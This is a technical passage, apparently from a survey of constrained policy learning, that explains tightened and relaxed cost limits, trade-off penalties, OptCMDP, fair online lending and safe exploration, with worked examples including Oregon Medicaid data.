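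Like the confidence widths in the running example, q must account for the number of policies the learner compares. An infeasible policy passes only if its estimated cost is at least q standard errors below its true cost. Sun therefore sets q so that, in large samples, the probability that any policy's estimate falls that far below its true cost is α. This uniformly bounds the probability of accepting an infeasible policy.

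For a single policy and α = 5%, q would be 1.64. For the Oregon application, Sun approximates the possible policies by a grid with 11 income thresholds for each of three household types, or 1,331 combinations. Sun then uses 10,000 simulated draws to find q = 2.56. Dividing the 5% equally among the 1,331 combinations, as if they were unrelated, would give about 3.96. The simulated value is lower because similar policies cover many of the same people, so their errors tend to go in the same direction.

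Tightening the check can reduce reward. When the middle policy's cost is exactly at the limit of 0.10, it passes the tightened check at most about 5% of the time in large samples, so the learner nearly always chooses the cautious policy and loses 0.20 in reward. If the best feasible policy's cost is strictly below the limit, this loss disappears as the sample grows. Sun shows that letting α fall to zero slowly enough then gives both feasibility and optimality, but only pointwise, because the required sample grows without bound as the best policy's cost approaches the limit.

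Tightening deals with errors in the cost estimates, but the learner still picks the policy with the highest estimated reward, which tends to favour policies whose rewards it has overestimated. A related method in *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) picks the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward, which also gives the policymaker a minimum reward to rely on.

### Charging a bounded price for overspending

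The second remedy secures welfare efficiency and gives up feasibility. The learner picks the policy that maximises

r̂(π) − λ̄ max(0, ĉ(π) − τ),

where λ̄ is a price for each unit of overspending that the designer fixes in advance. (Lagrange multiplier methods instead adjust the price during learning.) A strict limit is equivalent to an unbounded price. Capping the price at λ̄ describes a government that can borrow to cover a deficit and will do so if the benefit justifies the interest. Sun calls this the trade-off rule.

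Unlike a penalty on total cost, a penalty on only the cost above the limit gives the learner no reason to reduce cost further once it meets the limit. In the altered running example, where the middle policy earns 0.65, no fixed penalty on total cost selects that policy. A penalty on the excess selects it at any weight above 2.5, because the middle policy incurs no penalty while the bold one incurs 0.10 times the weight.

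The method avoids the previous failures because a small error in a cost estimate now changes a policy's score only slightly. With λ̄ = 3 and an estimated cost of 0.103, the original middle policy's score falls from 0.70 to 0.691, which is still the highest. For the same reason, the learner would keep choosing the middle policy if its true cost were 0.101, even with unlimited data.

A short argument bounds the overspending. Suppose first that the learner knows the true rewards and costs, and let π̃ be the policy it picks. The best feasible policy π* pays no penalty, so its score is r(π*), and π̃ must score at least as much. If π̃ exceeds the limit, rearranging gives

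c(π̃) − τ ≤ (r(π̃) − r(π*)) / λ̄.

The learner therefore exceeds the cost limit only if it gains at least λ̄ in reward per unit of excess cost. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the excess is at most 1/λ̄.

Sun states the same bound for the policy π̂ chosen from estimates, with a probability that approaches one. The proof supports it only up to an error that vanishes as n grows. If every estimated reward is within e_r of the truth and every estimated cost within e_c, the proof's steps give

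c(π̂) − τ ≤ (r(π̂) − r(π*)) / λ̄ + 2e_r/λ̄ + 2e_c,

r(π̂) ≥ r(π*) − 2e_r − 2λ̄e_c.

A larger λ̄ reduces how far the policy may exceed the cost limit but weakens the guarantee on reward. With costs estimated to within 0.015, the last term in the second line is 0.09 at λ̄ = 3. At λ̄ = 100 it is 3, which leaves no guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1. As λ̄ grows further, the method turns into the raw comparison with the limit.

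### Medicaid in Oregon

Sun applies these methods to Medicaid, the health-insurance programme in the Oregon experiment. The state covers adults with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty level. Sun asks whether income thresholds that vary with the number of children could improve health without costing more than the current policy. The cost is therefore the difference in spending from that policy, and its limit is zero.

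Sun uses data from a lottery for Medicaid eligibility, covering the 10,135 people who answered both the initial survey and a follow-up a year later. The reward is the increase in the share of people who rate their health as good or better. The cost is a person's estimated annual health spending, minus $6,000 if the person enrolled. Oregon spent roughly that much per adult enrollee in 2014. Sun observes the cost under eligibility only for lottery winners, so Sun weights their results by the inverse of their probability of winning, with a statistical adjustment, to represent the whole sample. Standard errors are in brackets.

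| Children in household | People | Health gain from eligibility (percentage points) | Extra cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,758 | 3.1 (1) | $651 ($138) |
| One | 1,736 | 10.3 (2) | $348 ($247) |
| Two or more | 2,641 | 1.5 (2) | −$275 ($150) |
| All | 10,135 | 4.0 (1) | $358 ($97) |

The raw comparison sets a threshold for childless adults far below the current one, and the resulting policy's estimated cost is −$0.60 per person, just under the limit. The tightened limit is much stricter. A policy that covered everyone would pass only if its estimated cost were about −$248 or lower, which is 2.56 times its standard error of $97 below zero. In an earlier version of Sun's paper, the method with the tightened limit selected a policy with an estimated cost of −$140.

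To apply the trade-off rule, Sun needs a dollar value for health. Previous research suggests that moving from poor or fair health to good health is worth about 0.6 of a year in full health, and that such a year is worth $100,000. One more person in good health therefore justifies up to $60,000 of overspending. At this value, the method raises the thresholds for households with children above the current level, and the selected policy exceeds the limit by an estimated $110 per person.

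These results don't show which policy is best, because nobody knows the true costs. Sun therefore also runs a simulation that treats the Oregon sample as the whole population and its estimates as the truth. In this population, the best feasible policy improves health by 3.8 percentage points. Sun draws 500 random samples of the original size, applies each method to each sample and evaluates the chosen policy in the full population.

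| | Raw comparison | Tightened limit (α = 5%) | Trade-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the limit | 35.4% of samples | 8% | 79.6% |
| Earns less than the best feasible policy | 87.0% of samples | 98.6% | 37.6% |
| Average loss of reward, relative to the best feasible policy | 6% | 60% | −2% (a gain) |
| Average cost per person, relative to the limit | −$3 | −$57 | $105 |

The policy chosen by the raw comparison exceeds the limit in about a third of samples. It is almost never the best feasible policy, but it usually comes close. Tightening the limit loses most of the available health gain, partly because the standard errors are large and partly because households with two or more children, the only group whose coverage appears to save money, also have the smallest health gain.

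The 8% is too high to confirm the 5% guarantee for the tightened limit, though Sun regards it as confirmation. If the true rate were 5%, a simulation with 500 samples would rarely give more than 7%. The guarantee holds only as the sample size tends to infinity, and a sample of about 10,000 people with very uneven medical costs is apparently not large enough for it to be accurate.

The trade-off rule also falls short of its large-sample guarantee. It broke the limit in 79.6% of samples and produced less health than the best feasible policy in 37.6%, so it must have done both in at least 17%, which the exact bound on overspending rules out. Its average gain was 2% on 3.8 percentage points, or about 0.08 points. At the rule's price of $60,000 per person in good health, that is worth roughly $46, but the average overspending was $105. Sun concludes that the violations are limited on average,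 which is true in dollars, but in samples of this size the average overspending was about twice what that price could justify.

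## Relaxing the limit by a slack that shrinks with more rounds

Sun's impossibility theorem applies to a learner that must not exceed the limit at all. If small excesses are acceptable, the learner can relax the limit by a slack that shrinks with more rounds. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the relaxed limit.

### Why the best policy always qualifies

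Suppose that in round t, the learner's cost estimate for every policy, ĉ_t(π), is within w_t of the true cost c(π). The learner sets the slack equal to w_t and keeps every policy with ĉ_t(π) ≤ τ + w_t. The proof that this works is short:

- If a policy is feasible, then ĉ_t(π) ≤ c(π) + w_t ≤ τ + w_t, so the learner keeps it. In particular, it keeps the best feasible policy π*.
- If the learner keeps a policy, then c(π) ≤ ĉ_t(π) + w_t ≤ τ + 2w_t, so the policy exceeds the limit by at most twice the confidence width.

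The factor of 2 is there because the learner has raised the limit by w_t and may also have underestimated the cost by w_t. Most papers write the same test as ĉ_t(π) − w_t ≤ τ, which compares the optimistic cost estimate with the original limit.

Because π* is always among the candidates, the reward guarantee for problems with no cost limit also applies here. If every estimated reward is within e_t of its true value, the chosen policy earns at least r(π*) − 2e_t.

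In the running example, 1,000 observations of each policy give a width of 0.049. The learner keeps any policy with an estimated cost of up to 0.149, so it keeps the middle policy even if that policy's estimate is too high by the full width. No policy it keeps can have a true cost above 0.198. The bold policy's cost of 0.20 is just above that, so the learner excludes it.

With 100 observations, the width is 0.155 and the guarantee is much weaker, since the learner may keep policies with true costs of up to 0.41. It keeps the bold policy if that policy's estimated cost is at most 0.255. When the costs are injuries, this happens about 91% of the time, and the learner then usually plays the bold policy because it has the highest reward. After 10,000 observations, the highest true cost a kept policy can have falls to 0.131.

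### How fast the slack should shrink

Suppose for now that every round gives the learner one new observation of every policy. If the slack in round t is s_t, the policy the learner plays exceeds the limit by at most s_t + w_t. A smaller slack therefore reduces the violation, but if the slack is too small, the learner sometimes rejects π*.

With no slack, the learner makes the raw comparison that Sun analysed and rejects the middle policy about half the time, so its regret grows by about 0.10 per round on average. A slack of 1/t barely helps, because after 10,000 rounds it is 0.0001, while the standard error of the middle policy's estimated cost is 0.003.

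A fixed slack has the opposite fault. With a constant slack of 0.02, a learner that may randomise will end up playing the bold policy a fifth of the time and the middle policy the rest. This mixture has an expected cost of 0.12 and an expected reward of 0.74, compared with a reward of 0.70 for the middle policy alone. More data will not correct this, because the mixture satisfies the relaxed limit, so the positive violation keeps growing by 0.02 in every round.

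A slack of 1/√t shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error, so it stays large enough to protect the middle policy. It also has a modest total:

Σ 1/√t ≤ 1 + ∫₁ᵀ x^(−1/2) dx = 2√T − 1,

where the sum runs over rounds 1 to T. The table compares the options over a million rounds. The total is the most that the slack itself can add to the positive violation. Estimation errors can add a further amount of order √T in every row.

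| Slack in round t | Total over 1,000,000 rounds | How often the learner keeps the middle policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | About half the time |
| 1/t | 14 | Little more than half the time |
| 1/√t | 2,000 | In nearly every round |
| 1/t^(1/3) | 15,000 | In nearly every round |
| Always 0.02 | 20,000 | In nearly every round after the first thousand or so |

The slack of 1/t^(1/3) gave a pointwise guarantee in the earlier discussion of Sun's theorem. It keeps π* within the relaxed limit with more certainty than necessary and allows more violation. In practice, learners set the slack to the confidence width, which is 1/√t times a constant and a logarithmic factor.

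### When the learner sees only the cost of what it plays

In a bandit problem, the learner observes the cost of only the action it takes, so it gives each action its own width, based on how often it has played that action. The containment argument still applies to each action separately. An action that passes the test exceeds the limit by at most twice its width, which shrinks each time the learner plays that action.

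In the running example, the learner must drop the bold policy after playing it about 958 times. (This number would be somewhat larger with widths that hold in all rounds simultaneously.) Each of those plays adds 0.10 to the positive violation, so the total is at most about 96, even over a billion rounds.

With no slack, the learner can get stuck. If the middle policy's first few patients happen to suffer more injuries than usual, its estimated cost rises above the limit and the learner stops playing it. The learner then gets no more data on that policy, so it can't correct the estimate. A slack equal to the interval's width prevents this, because a policy with few observations has a wide interval and so stays available.

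An action that exceeds the limit by a smaller amount d takes longer to detect but adds less to the violation per round. By the earlier formula, the learner may play it about 9.6/d² times, which adds about 9.6/d to the violation. If the learner runs out of rounds first, the violation is at most dT. For a million rounds, the worst case is d ≈ 0.003, where the two expressions are equal, and the total is about 3,100, or roughly 3√T. With m actions, the total is at most of order √(mT). This is because an action played n times contributes an amount of order √n, and the sum is largest when the learner divides its rounds equally among the actions.

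Shipra Agrawal and Nikhil Devanur obtained this rate for both regret and violation, according to *Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* (Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2023). *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) uses the same construction. Its learner chooses among probability mixtures of actions, and the proof again begins by showing that the best mixture passes the relaxed test in every round.

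In *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, Genalti, Stradi and colleagues (2025) use a relaxed set even though rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. This works because the set depends only on the costs, which come from a fixed distribution. Their learner must also give every action a probability of at least 1/T, which could conflict with the cost limit. They therefore loosen the limit by a further m/T, where m is the number of actions. This adds up to only m over all T rounds.

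They call the relaxed set a "safe decision space" and suggest that a learner choosing from it stays within the limit in every round. But the test for membership uses optimistic cost estimates, so members of the set can exceed the limit by twice the width. For this method, they prove only the weaker guarantee that positive violation grows more slowly than T.

### OptCMDP

Efroni and colleagues extended Agrawal and Devanur's method to constrained Markov decision processes with an algorithm called OptCMDP. The learner plays K episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions. Before each episode, it does the following:

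1. For every step h, state s and action a, it counts its past visits, n, and averages the rewards, costs and next states that it observed.
2. It computes a confidence width for each average. For rewards and costs the width is √(L/n), where L is a logarithmic term. For the probability p of moving to a given next state, it is of order √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) + 1/n, where p̂ is the estimate of p.
3. It adds the width to each estimated reward and subtracts it from each estimated cost, so that both are optimistic.
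4. It searches over all policies and all transition probabilities within their widths, and picks the pair with the highest optimistic reward among those whose optimistic cost is at most τ.

It then plays the chosen policy for one episode and adds the results to its data.

The fourth step looks hard because a policy's cost depends on the product of two unknowns, the occupancy measure μ and the transition probabilities p. Efroni and colleagues treat the product itself as the unknown. Let z(s,a,s′) be the probability that the learner is in state s at a given step, takes action a and moves to s′. The requirement that p(s′ | s,a) be at most p̂ + β, where β is the width, then becomes

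z(s,a,s′) ≤ (p̂ + β) × Σ_y z(s,a,y),

where the sum runs over all next states y. This is linear in z, and so are the lower bound on p, the balance conditions and the cost limit. The learner can therefore solve a linear program and recover the policy from z by division.

The program has a solution whenever some feasible policy exists and all the estimates are within their widths. The true transition probabilities are then among the candidates, and under them a feasible policy's optimistic cost is no higher than its true cost, which is at most τ. The learner doesn't need to know a feasible policy in advance, and the margin can be zero. By contrast, tightening the limit can leave the learner with no policy that satisfies it.

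The bound on positive violation follows from splitting the excess in episode k into two parts. Let c̃_k(π_k) be the optimistic cost of the policy that the learner plays. Then

c(π_k) − τ = [c(π_k) − c̃_k(π_k)] + [c̃_k(π_k) − τ].

The linear program ensures that the second bracket is never positive, so the excess is at most the estimation error in the first bracket. A step that the learner has visited n times contributes an error of order 1/√n from its cost and up to H√N/√n from its transitions, where N is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. The factor H appears because a wrong prediction of the next state can affect the cost of every remaining step.

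The learner makes HK visits in total, spread over SAH combinations of state, action and step. By the same reasoning as for m actions, the sum of 1/√n over all visits is at most of order H√(SAK). Multiplying by H√N gives

positive violation ≤ order of √(SANH⁴K),

up to logarithms and a term of order (√N + H)H²SA that does not grow with K. Efroni and colleagues print the main term without the factor A, but the steps of their proof produce it. It also has to be there. With a limit too high to matter, the problem is an ordinary one, for which regret must be at least of order √(SAH³K) in the worst case, and a bound without A would fall below this when there are many actions.

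The same bound holds for a strict form of regret, which sums only the shortfalls in reward. The optimistic reward of π_k is at least the true reward of the best feasible policy, so any shortfall in episode k is again at most the estimation error. Efroni and colleagues can therefore bound the sum of the shortfalls without using extra reward from episodes that break the limit to offset them. A learner that alternates between policies that break the limit and overly cautious ones cannot have low regret by this measure.

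These guarantees become useful only after many episodes. In a small problem with 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and at most 5 next states per action, the bound on positive violation is about 2,236√K + 122,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. No episode can exceed the limit by more than 10, so the bound is informative only once it falls below 10K, which takes about 72,000 episodes. Including the logarithms raises that number. With 100,000 episodes and a 5% chance of error, the learner needs about 4,800 visits to a given state, action and step to bring the confidence width of its cost estimate down to 0.1.

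The linear program is also large, with S²AH unknowns, or 20,000 in this example. Efroni and colleagues offer a faster version, OptCMDP-bonus, which uses the estimated transition probabilities as they are and subtracts a larger amount from each cost to make up for their errors. This reduces the number of unknowns to SAH, or 1,000. The bound on the violation still grows like √K, but the term that does not depend on K becomes S²AH⁴(NH + S), or 1.4 billion in the example, so the bound is uninformative for the first 140 million episodes.

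Later work needs far fewer episodes to find a good final policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes are enough to return a policy that is within ε of the best reward and exceeds the limit by at most ε. This matches the minimum for problems with no cost limit.

Their learner uses optimistic cost estimates and also raises the limit by a small slack. It solves the relaxed problem with a Lagrange multiplier, a method that normally depends on the margin. This slack guarantees a positive margin in the relaxed problem even if the original has none. However, their measure of violation during learning is signed, so rounds below the limit can offset rounds above it.

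If the final policy may not exceed the limit at all, Liu and colleagues need on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ is the margin. This is H²/ζ² times as many as when small violations are allowed, or 100 times as many with 10 steps per episode and a margin of 1.

### Loans, with labels only for accepted applicants

OptCMDP can far exceed the limit in its early episodes. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that must keep the excess small in every round.

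The main example is a lender. In each round, an applicant arrives from a fixed but unknown population, and the lender accepts or rejects the application. The lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Employers and parole boards face the same difficulty, since they never see how well a rejected candidate would have done the job or whether a prisoner they did not release would have reoffended.

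The applicants belong to two groups. A group's false positive rate is the share of its applicants who would not repay that the lender accepts. The cost c(π) is the absolute difference between the two groups' false positive rates, and it must not exceed τ. The lender wants to make as few mistakes as possible, where a mistake is lending to someone who defaults or refusing someone who would have repaid. It chooses from a finite class of classifiers and may randomise among them.

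The simplest way to enforce such a limit is to compute the false positive rates from past loans, which include only applicants the lender accepted. If it has mostly accepted applicants with high incomes, the defaulters in its data will mostly have high incomes too, and a classifier can look fair on them while treating poorer applicants from the two groups very differently. The lender would then keep collecting the same unrepresentative data.

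Bechavod and colleagues avoid this by having the lender accept everyone for about the first √T rounds. This policy has a false positive rate of 1 in both groups, so the difference is zero and the policy is feasible. The lender also sees every applicant's outcome in these rounds, and can use it to check whether each classifier in the class would have judged that applicant correctly.

The confidence width after √T observations is of order 1/√(√T), or T^(−1/4), and the lender uses this width as its slack. It forms the set of all policies that randomise between at most two classifiers and have an estimated cost of at most τ plus the slack. Two classifiers are enough for the best policy because there is only one cost limit. By the same containment argument as before, with high probability the set contains every feasible policy of this kind, and none of its members exceeds the limit by more than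 about twice the slack.

For the remaining rounds, the lender runs a bandit algorithm that chooses only from this set. Such an algorithm needs to see the loss from each decision, but the lender doesn't know whether a refusal was a mistake. Bechavod and colleagues change the losses to get around this:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss if accepted | 0 | 1 |
| Original loss if rejected | 1 | 0 |
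| New loss if accepted | 0 | 2 |
| New loss if rejected | 1 | 1 |

The new loss is higher by exactly 1 for every applicant who would default, whatever the lender decides, so comparisons between policies don't change. But a refusal now always has a loss of 1, so the lender can record that loss without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid.

The lender's total regret is at most √T from the rounds in which it accepts everyone, plus the bandit algorithm's regret, which is also of order √T up to logarithms. Bechavod and colleagues show that the second phase runs in a reasonable time if the lender has a routine for finding the best classifier without a fairness limit. A standard bandit algorithm called EXP4 would achieve the same regret but would have to track exponentially many policies.

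### Less slack costs more regret

The lender can use a smaller slack if it accepts everyone for longer. If it does so for T^(2α) rounds, where α is between 1/4 and 1/2, the slack is of order T^(−α) and the regret is of order T^(2α). The table gives the values for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column is the slack times the number of rounds, which is the total positive violation the slack permits.

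| α | Regret, T^(2α) | Slack, T^(−α) | Total violation permitted, T^(1−α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 31,600 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| 3/8 | 31,600 | 0.0056 | 5,600 |
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Halving the slack quadruples the regret, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. In the last row, the lender accepts everyone in every round and learns nothing it can use. Setting α below 1/4 would increase the slack for no benefit, since the bandit phase has regret of order √T anyway.

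The bandit phase improves the regret rate only when α is below 1/3. A simpler lender could accept everyone for T^(2α) rounds and then commit to the policy that looks best. That policy would fall short by about T^(−α) per round, or T^(1−α) in total. When α is at least 1/3, this shortfall is no larger than the regret from the first phase, so the simpler method has the same rate. At α = 1/4, its regret would be of order 31,600 instead of 1,000.

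The ignored constants also matter. If 10% of applicants default and a fifth belong to the smaller group, accepting everyone for 1,000 rounds produces about 20 defaulters from that group. With so few defaulters, the standard error of a false positive rate near one half is 0.11, so a realistic slack would be several times the 0.032 in the table.

The lender also fixes this slack once, whereas the slack in OptCMDP shrinks with more rounds. At α = 1/4, no round after the first phase exceeds the limit by more than a small amount, but the total violation can reach the order of T^(3/4). A slack that starts large and shrinks like 1/√t permits a total violation of only about 2,000 over a million rounds, but most of it comes early, when single rounds can be far above the limit. The better choice depends on whether a few serious violations are worse than many slight ones.

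### Why no method can do better

Bechavod and colleagues prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. For any lender that stays within a slack of s = T^(−α) in every round, there is a problem in which its regret is of order at least T^(2α) compared with the best policy that treats the groups exactly equally. Like Sun's proof, theirs uses two nearly identical populations, but it also gives a rate.

The lender can accept everyone, reject everyone, or use one of two better classifiers, h₁ and h₂. The limit on the difference is zero, so a slack of s allows the lender a difference of at most s.

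| Classifier | Error rate, population 1 | Difference, population 1 | Error rate, population 2 | Difference, population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| h₁ | 0.25 | 4s | 0.25 − 2s | 0 |
| h₂ | 0.25 − 2s | 0 | 0.25 | 4s |

In population 1, the lender may use h₁ with probability at most 1/4, since 4s × 1/4 = s. The same limit applies to h₂ in population 2. If the lender knew which population it faced, it would use the fair classifier.

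But the two populations are hard to tell apart. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one observation helps to distinguish them, is at most 64s². By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event after t observations differs between the populations by at most √(32s²t). For the first 0.01²/(32s²) rounds, the difference is at most 0.01.

During that time, the lender behaves almost identically in both populations, so the restriction from each also applies in the other. In population 1, it can use h₁ with probability at most 0.25 + δ, where δ is the permitted chance of ever breaking the relaxed limit. It can use h₂ with probability at most 0.26 + δ, because its limit for h₂ in population 2 is 0.25 + δ. In the remaining cases, which have probability at least 0.49 − 2δ, it must accept or reject everyone. Each such round adds at least 0.25 to its expected number of mistakes.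 The number of rounds in this period is proportional to 1/s², or T^(2α), and so is the regret.

The proof counts one observation per round whether or not the lender accepts the applicant, so the bound would hold even if the lender saw every outcome. The missing labels make the problem harder, but the trade-off arises because the lender must be nearly fair before it has enough data to tell which classifier is fair.

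The bound shows the rate at which regret grows, but a lender can't use it to estimate how much regret to expect. For a million rounds, the proof guarantees a period of confusion of only about three rounds, even with α close to 1/2. A more careful choice of constants would lengthen that period.

### What the argument depends on

All of these methods assume that the true costs are fixed, so estimates become steadily more accurate as data accumulate. If the costs change, old observations become misleading, and a learner that averages all its data reacts more slowly the more old observations it has. Suppose the middle policy costs 0.10 for 10,000 rounds and then 0.15 because the patients are older. With the width from the running example, the learner needs about 3,600 more rounds to exclude the policy. If the change came after a million rounds, the learner would need about 31,000 more.

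The learner could discard old data, but its widths would then stop shrinking. Genalti and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Shie Mannor and colleagues that if an adversary chooses both rewards and costs, no algorithm can keep regret and violation both growing more slowly than T. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) therefore aims for bounds on positive violation that worsen gradually with how much the costs change.

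A policy's average cost can change even if the cost of each action in each situation stays the same, because the mix of situations may shift. Slivkins and colleagues give an example with a fixed budget. In the first half of the rounds, every customer offers a medium reward. In the second half, either all customers offer a high reward or all offer a low one. The learner must decide whether to spend its budget before it knows which will happen, so on at least one of the two sequences it loses an amount proportional to T.

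The limit can be unknown as long as it is fixed. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) covers a learner that estimates τ from data and uses an optimistic value for it. For the containment argument to hold, the slack must now equal the sum of the widths for the cost and the limit. Regret and violation are both still of order √T.

The cost feedback must also be unbiased. A confidence width accounts for random error but not for error that is the same in every observation. If half of all injuries go unreported, the bold policy's recorded cost is 0.10. The learner will keep that policy however much data it collects, and will play it because it has the highest reward. Bias in the other direction can permanently exclude the best feasible policy. The lender avoids one source of bias by accepting everyone at first, which it can do only because its limit allows it. A hospital that wants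 to limit injuries has no policy that is both harmless and informative about every treatment.

Finally, the observations must give information about policies the learner has not yet tried. In the lending problem, each accepted applicant gives information about every classifier. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) points out that a rejected applicant provides no feedback, even about the policy in use. In OptCMDP, a visit to a state improves the cost estimate of every policy that passes through that state. If a learner had an unlimited supply of unrelated drugs, it could try a new one every day. No drug would then have enough data to fail the relaxed test, and the violation could grow in proportion to T.

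*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) makes this condition precise. Its learner keeps every cost function that fits the data well enough, and allows an action if at least one of those functions puts the action's cost within the limit. The violation then depends on the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's cost could still surprise a learner with accurate estimates for all the earlier ones.

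If the cost is a weighted sum of d known features, the eluder dimension is of order d, so the total violation is of order d√T, both up to logarithmic factors. This holds even with infinitely many actions. Sridharan and Yoo state their bound for signed violation, but the same reasoning covers positive violation, because the excess in each round is at most the disagreement among the remaining cost functions, which is never negative. Their approach also works when an adversary chooses the situations, because it compares the learner with the best action that is safe in every situation and doesn't let the learner save budget for later rounds.

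## Tightening the limit to stay safe while learning

A learner that relaxes the limit violates it in some rounds, mostly early ones. If those violations do lasting harm, the learner can subtract the confidence width from the limit instead of adding it. It then accepts a policy only if its pessimistic cost estimate, ĉ(π) + w, is at most τ. Whenever the estimates are within their widths, c(π) ≤ ĉ(π) + w ≤ τ, so every policy the learner accepts is feasible. Sun's tightened check does the same with fixed data, but here the learner gathers its own data and must stay within the limit in every round.

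However, feasible policies can fail the test. An estimate can be too high by w, so a policy is sure to pass only if its true cost is at most τ − 2w. In the running example, 100 observations of each policy give a width of 0.155. This exceeds the limit of 0.10, so no policy can pass, not even one with no recorded injuries. With 1,000 observations, 2w is 0.098. The cautious policy's true cost is only 0.08 below the limit, so it may still fail. It is sure to pass only after about 1,500 observations.

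### Why the learner needs a safe policy to start from

Before the first round the learner has no data, so no policy meets the tightened limit, but it must still choose one. Suppose it has two treatments, A and B, and doesn't know which is the cautious policy and which is the bold one. If A is the bold policy, the learner may give A with probability at most 0.44, since any higher share pushes the expected cost above 0.10. If B is the bold policy, the learner must give A with probability at least 0.56. No probability satisfies both conditions, so no learner can guarantee a feasible first round without prior knowledge. This is why methods with zero violation assume a known safe policy, written π⁰, such as the treatment a hospital already uses.

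Knowing a safe policy is not always enough to learn safely. In a bandit problem with unrelated actions, playing the safe action gives no information about the others. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that if the limit applies to the expected cost of each individual action, the learner can never try anything new, and the problem has no solution.

If the limit applies to the expected cost of a randomised policy, the learner can take an untested action with a small probability. Costs in the running example never exceed 1. If the learner knows that the cautious policy costs 0.02, it can give an untested treatment with probability p as long as 0.02(1 − p) + p ≤ 0.10. This allows p up to about 0.08, so about one patient in twelve can receive the untested treatment from the first round. That share can rise as the treatment's pessimistic cost estimate falls. As with any mixture, limiting the expected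 cost doesn't protect the patients who get the untested treatment.

### The mixing inequality

Randomisation also limits how much reward the learner loses by tightening. Let ζ = τ − c(π⁰) be the amount by which the cost of the known safe policy π⁰ falls below the limit τ. This equals the margin if π⁰ is the safest policy available, as the cautious policy is here, and is smaller than the margin otherwise.

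Suppose the learner lowers the limit by Δ, where Δ is at most ζ. Consider a mixture that plays π⁰ with probability Δ/ζ and the best feasible policy π* the rest of the time. Its cost is at most

(1 − Δ/ζ) τ + (Δ/ζ)(τ − ζ) = τ − Δ,

so it satisfies the tightened limit. Its reward is r(π*) − (Δ/ζ)(r(π*) − r(π⁰)). The best policy under the tightened limit earns at least as much as this mixture, which gives the mixing inequality:

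reward lost by tightening ≤ Δ × (r(π*) − r(π⁰)) / ζ.

The same argument works in a Markov decision process. The learner could draw one of the two policies at the start of each episode, or follow a single policy whose occupancy measure is the weighted average of theirs. Reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so both options give the same expected reward and cost. The learner never has to compute this mixture, because it is only used to prove that the tightened set contains a good policy.

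With 10,000 observations of each policy in the running example, w is 0.0155. A policy is sure to qualify if its true cost is at most 0.10 − 2w, or 0.069, so Δ is 0.031. A mixture of 39% cautious and 61% middle meets this condition and earns about 0.62, compared with an optimum of 0.70. With a million observations, the guaranteed reward rises to 0.69. A learner that cannot randomise nearly always ends up with the cautious policy, which earns 0.50, however much data it collects.

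This is how a randomising learner avoids Sun's impossibility theorem, which requires a fixed gap in reward between the best policy and every feasible policy that costs less than the limit. With mixing, the reward approaches that of the best policy as the cost approaches the limit. For example, a mixture with a cost of 0.099 earns 0.6975, and one with a cost of 0.0999 earns 0.69975. The result is also uniform in Sun's sense, because if the margin is at least some fixed amount under every distribution in a class, the same sample size limits the loss for all of them.

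The guarantee weakens as the margin ζ shrinks, because ζ is in the denominator. In the running example, the learner needs about 600,000 observations of each policy to be sure of losing no more than 0.01 by tightening. If the cautious policy cost 0.092 instead of 0.02, the margin would be 0.008, a tenth of its current size, and the learner would need 60 million. With no margin, the learner has no safer policy to mix in, and the impossibility result applies again.

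Pacchiano and colleagues prove that every method faces some of this difficulty. Given enough rounds, any learner that respects the limit throughout has regret of at least (1 − r(π⁰)) / (21ζ²) on some problem, where ζ is the margin. This bound is only about 4 for the margin of 0.08, but about 24,000 for a margin of 0.001. If the margin is as small as 1/√T and the safe action earns at most half the maximum reward, regret must grow in proportion to T. Bechavod and colleagues' lower bound for the lender has the same form, since relaxing a limit of zero by a slack s leaves a margin of only s, and the regret is of order 1/s².

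### Pessimistic about cost, optimistic about reward

The usual proof of a regret bound, such as OptCMDP's, relies on optimism. The learner adds the confidence width to each reward estimate, so the chosen policy's optimistic reward is at least the best policy's true reward, and regret is at most the total estimation error.

Tightening breaks this argument, because the best policy may be outside the set the learner chooses from. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) repair it by adding a larger bonus to the rewards than to the costs. A simplified version of their proof shows how large the bonus must be. Suppose the learner knows the cost of π⁰ exactly, and its estimates of the reward and cost of π* each have width w.

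1. The pessimistic cost of π* is at most τ + 2w. A mixture that plays π* with probability γ = ζ/(ζ + 2w), and π⁰ otherwise, therefore has a pessimistic cost of at most τ and passes the test.
2. This mixture earns less than π* by (1 − γ)(r(π*) − r(π⁰)), which equals γ × 2w(r(π*) − r(π⁰))/ζ.
3. If the learner multiplies the width of each reward estimate by a factor α, the mixture's optimistic reward exceeds its true reward by at least (α − 1)γw.
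4. This surplus covers the loss in the second step if α is at least 1 + 2(r(π*) − r(π⁰))/ζ.

With that α, the optimistic reward of the mixture is at least the true reward of π*, and so is the optimistic reward of whatever policy the learner picks. The usual proof still works, but with the estimation errors multiplied by α. Since r(π*) is unknown, the learner uses 1, the highest possible reward, instead. This gives α = 1 + 2 × 0.5/0.08 = 13.5 in the running example, and the regret bound grows by the same factor.

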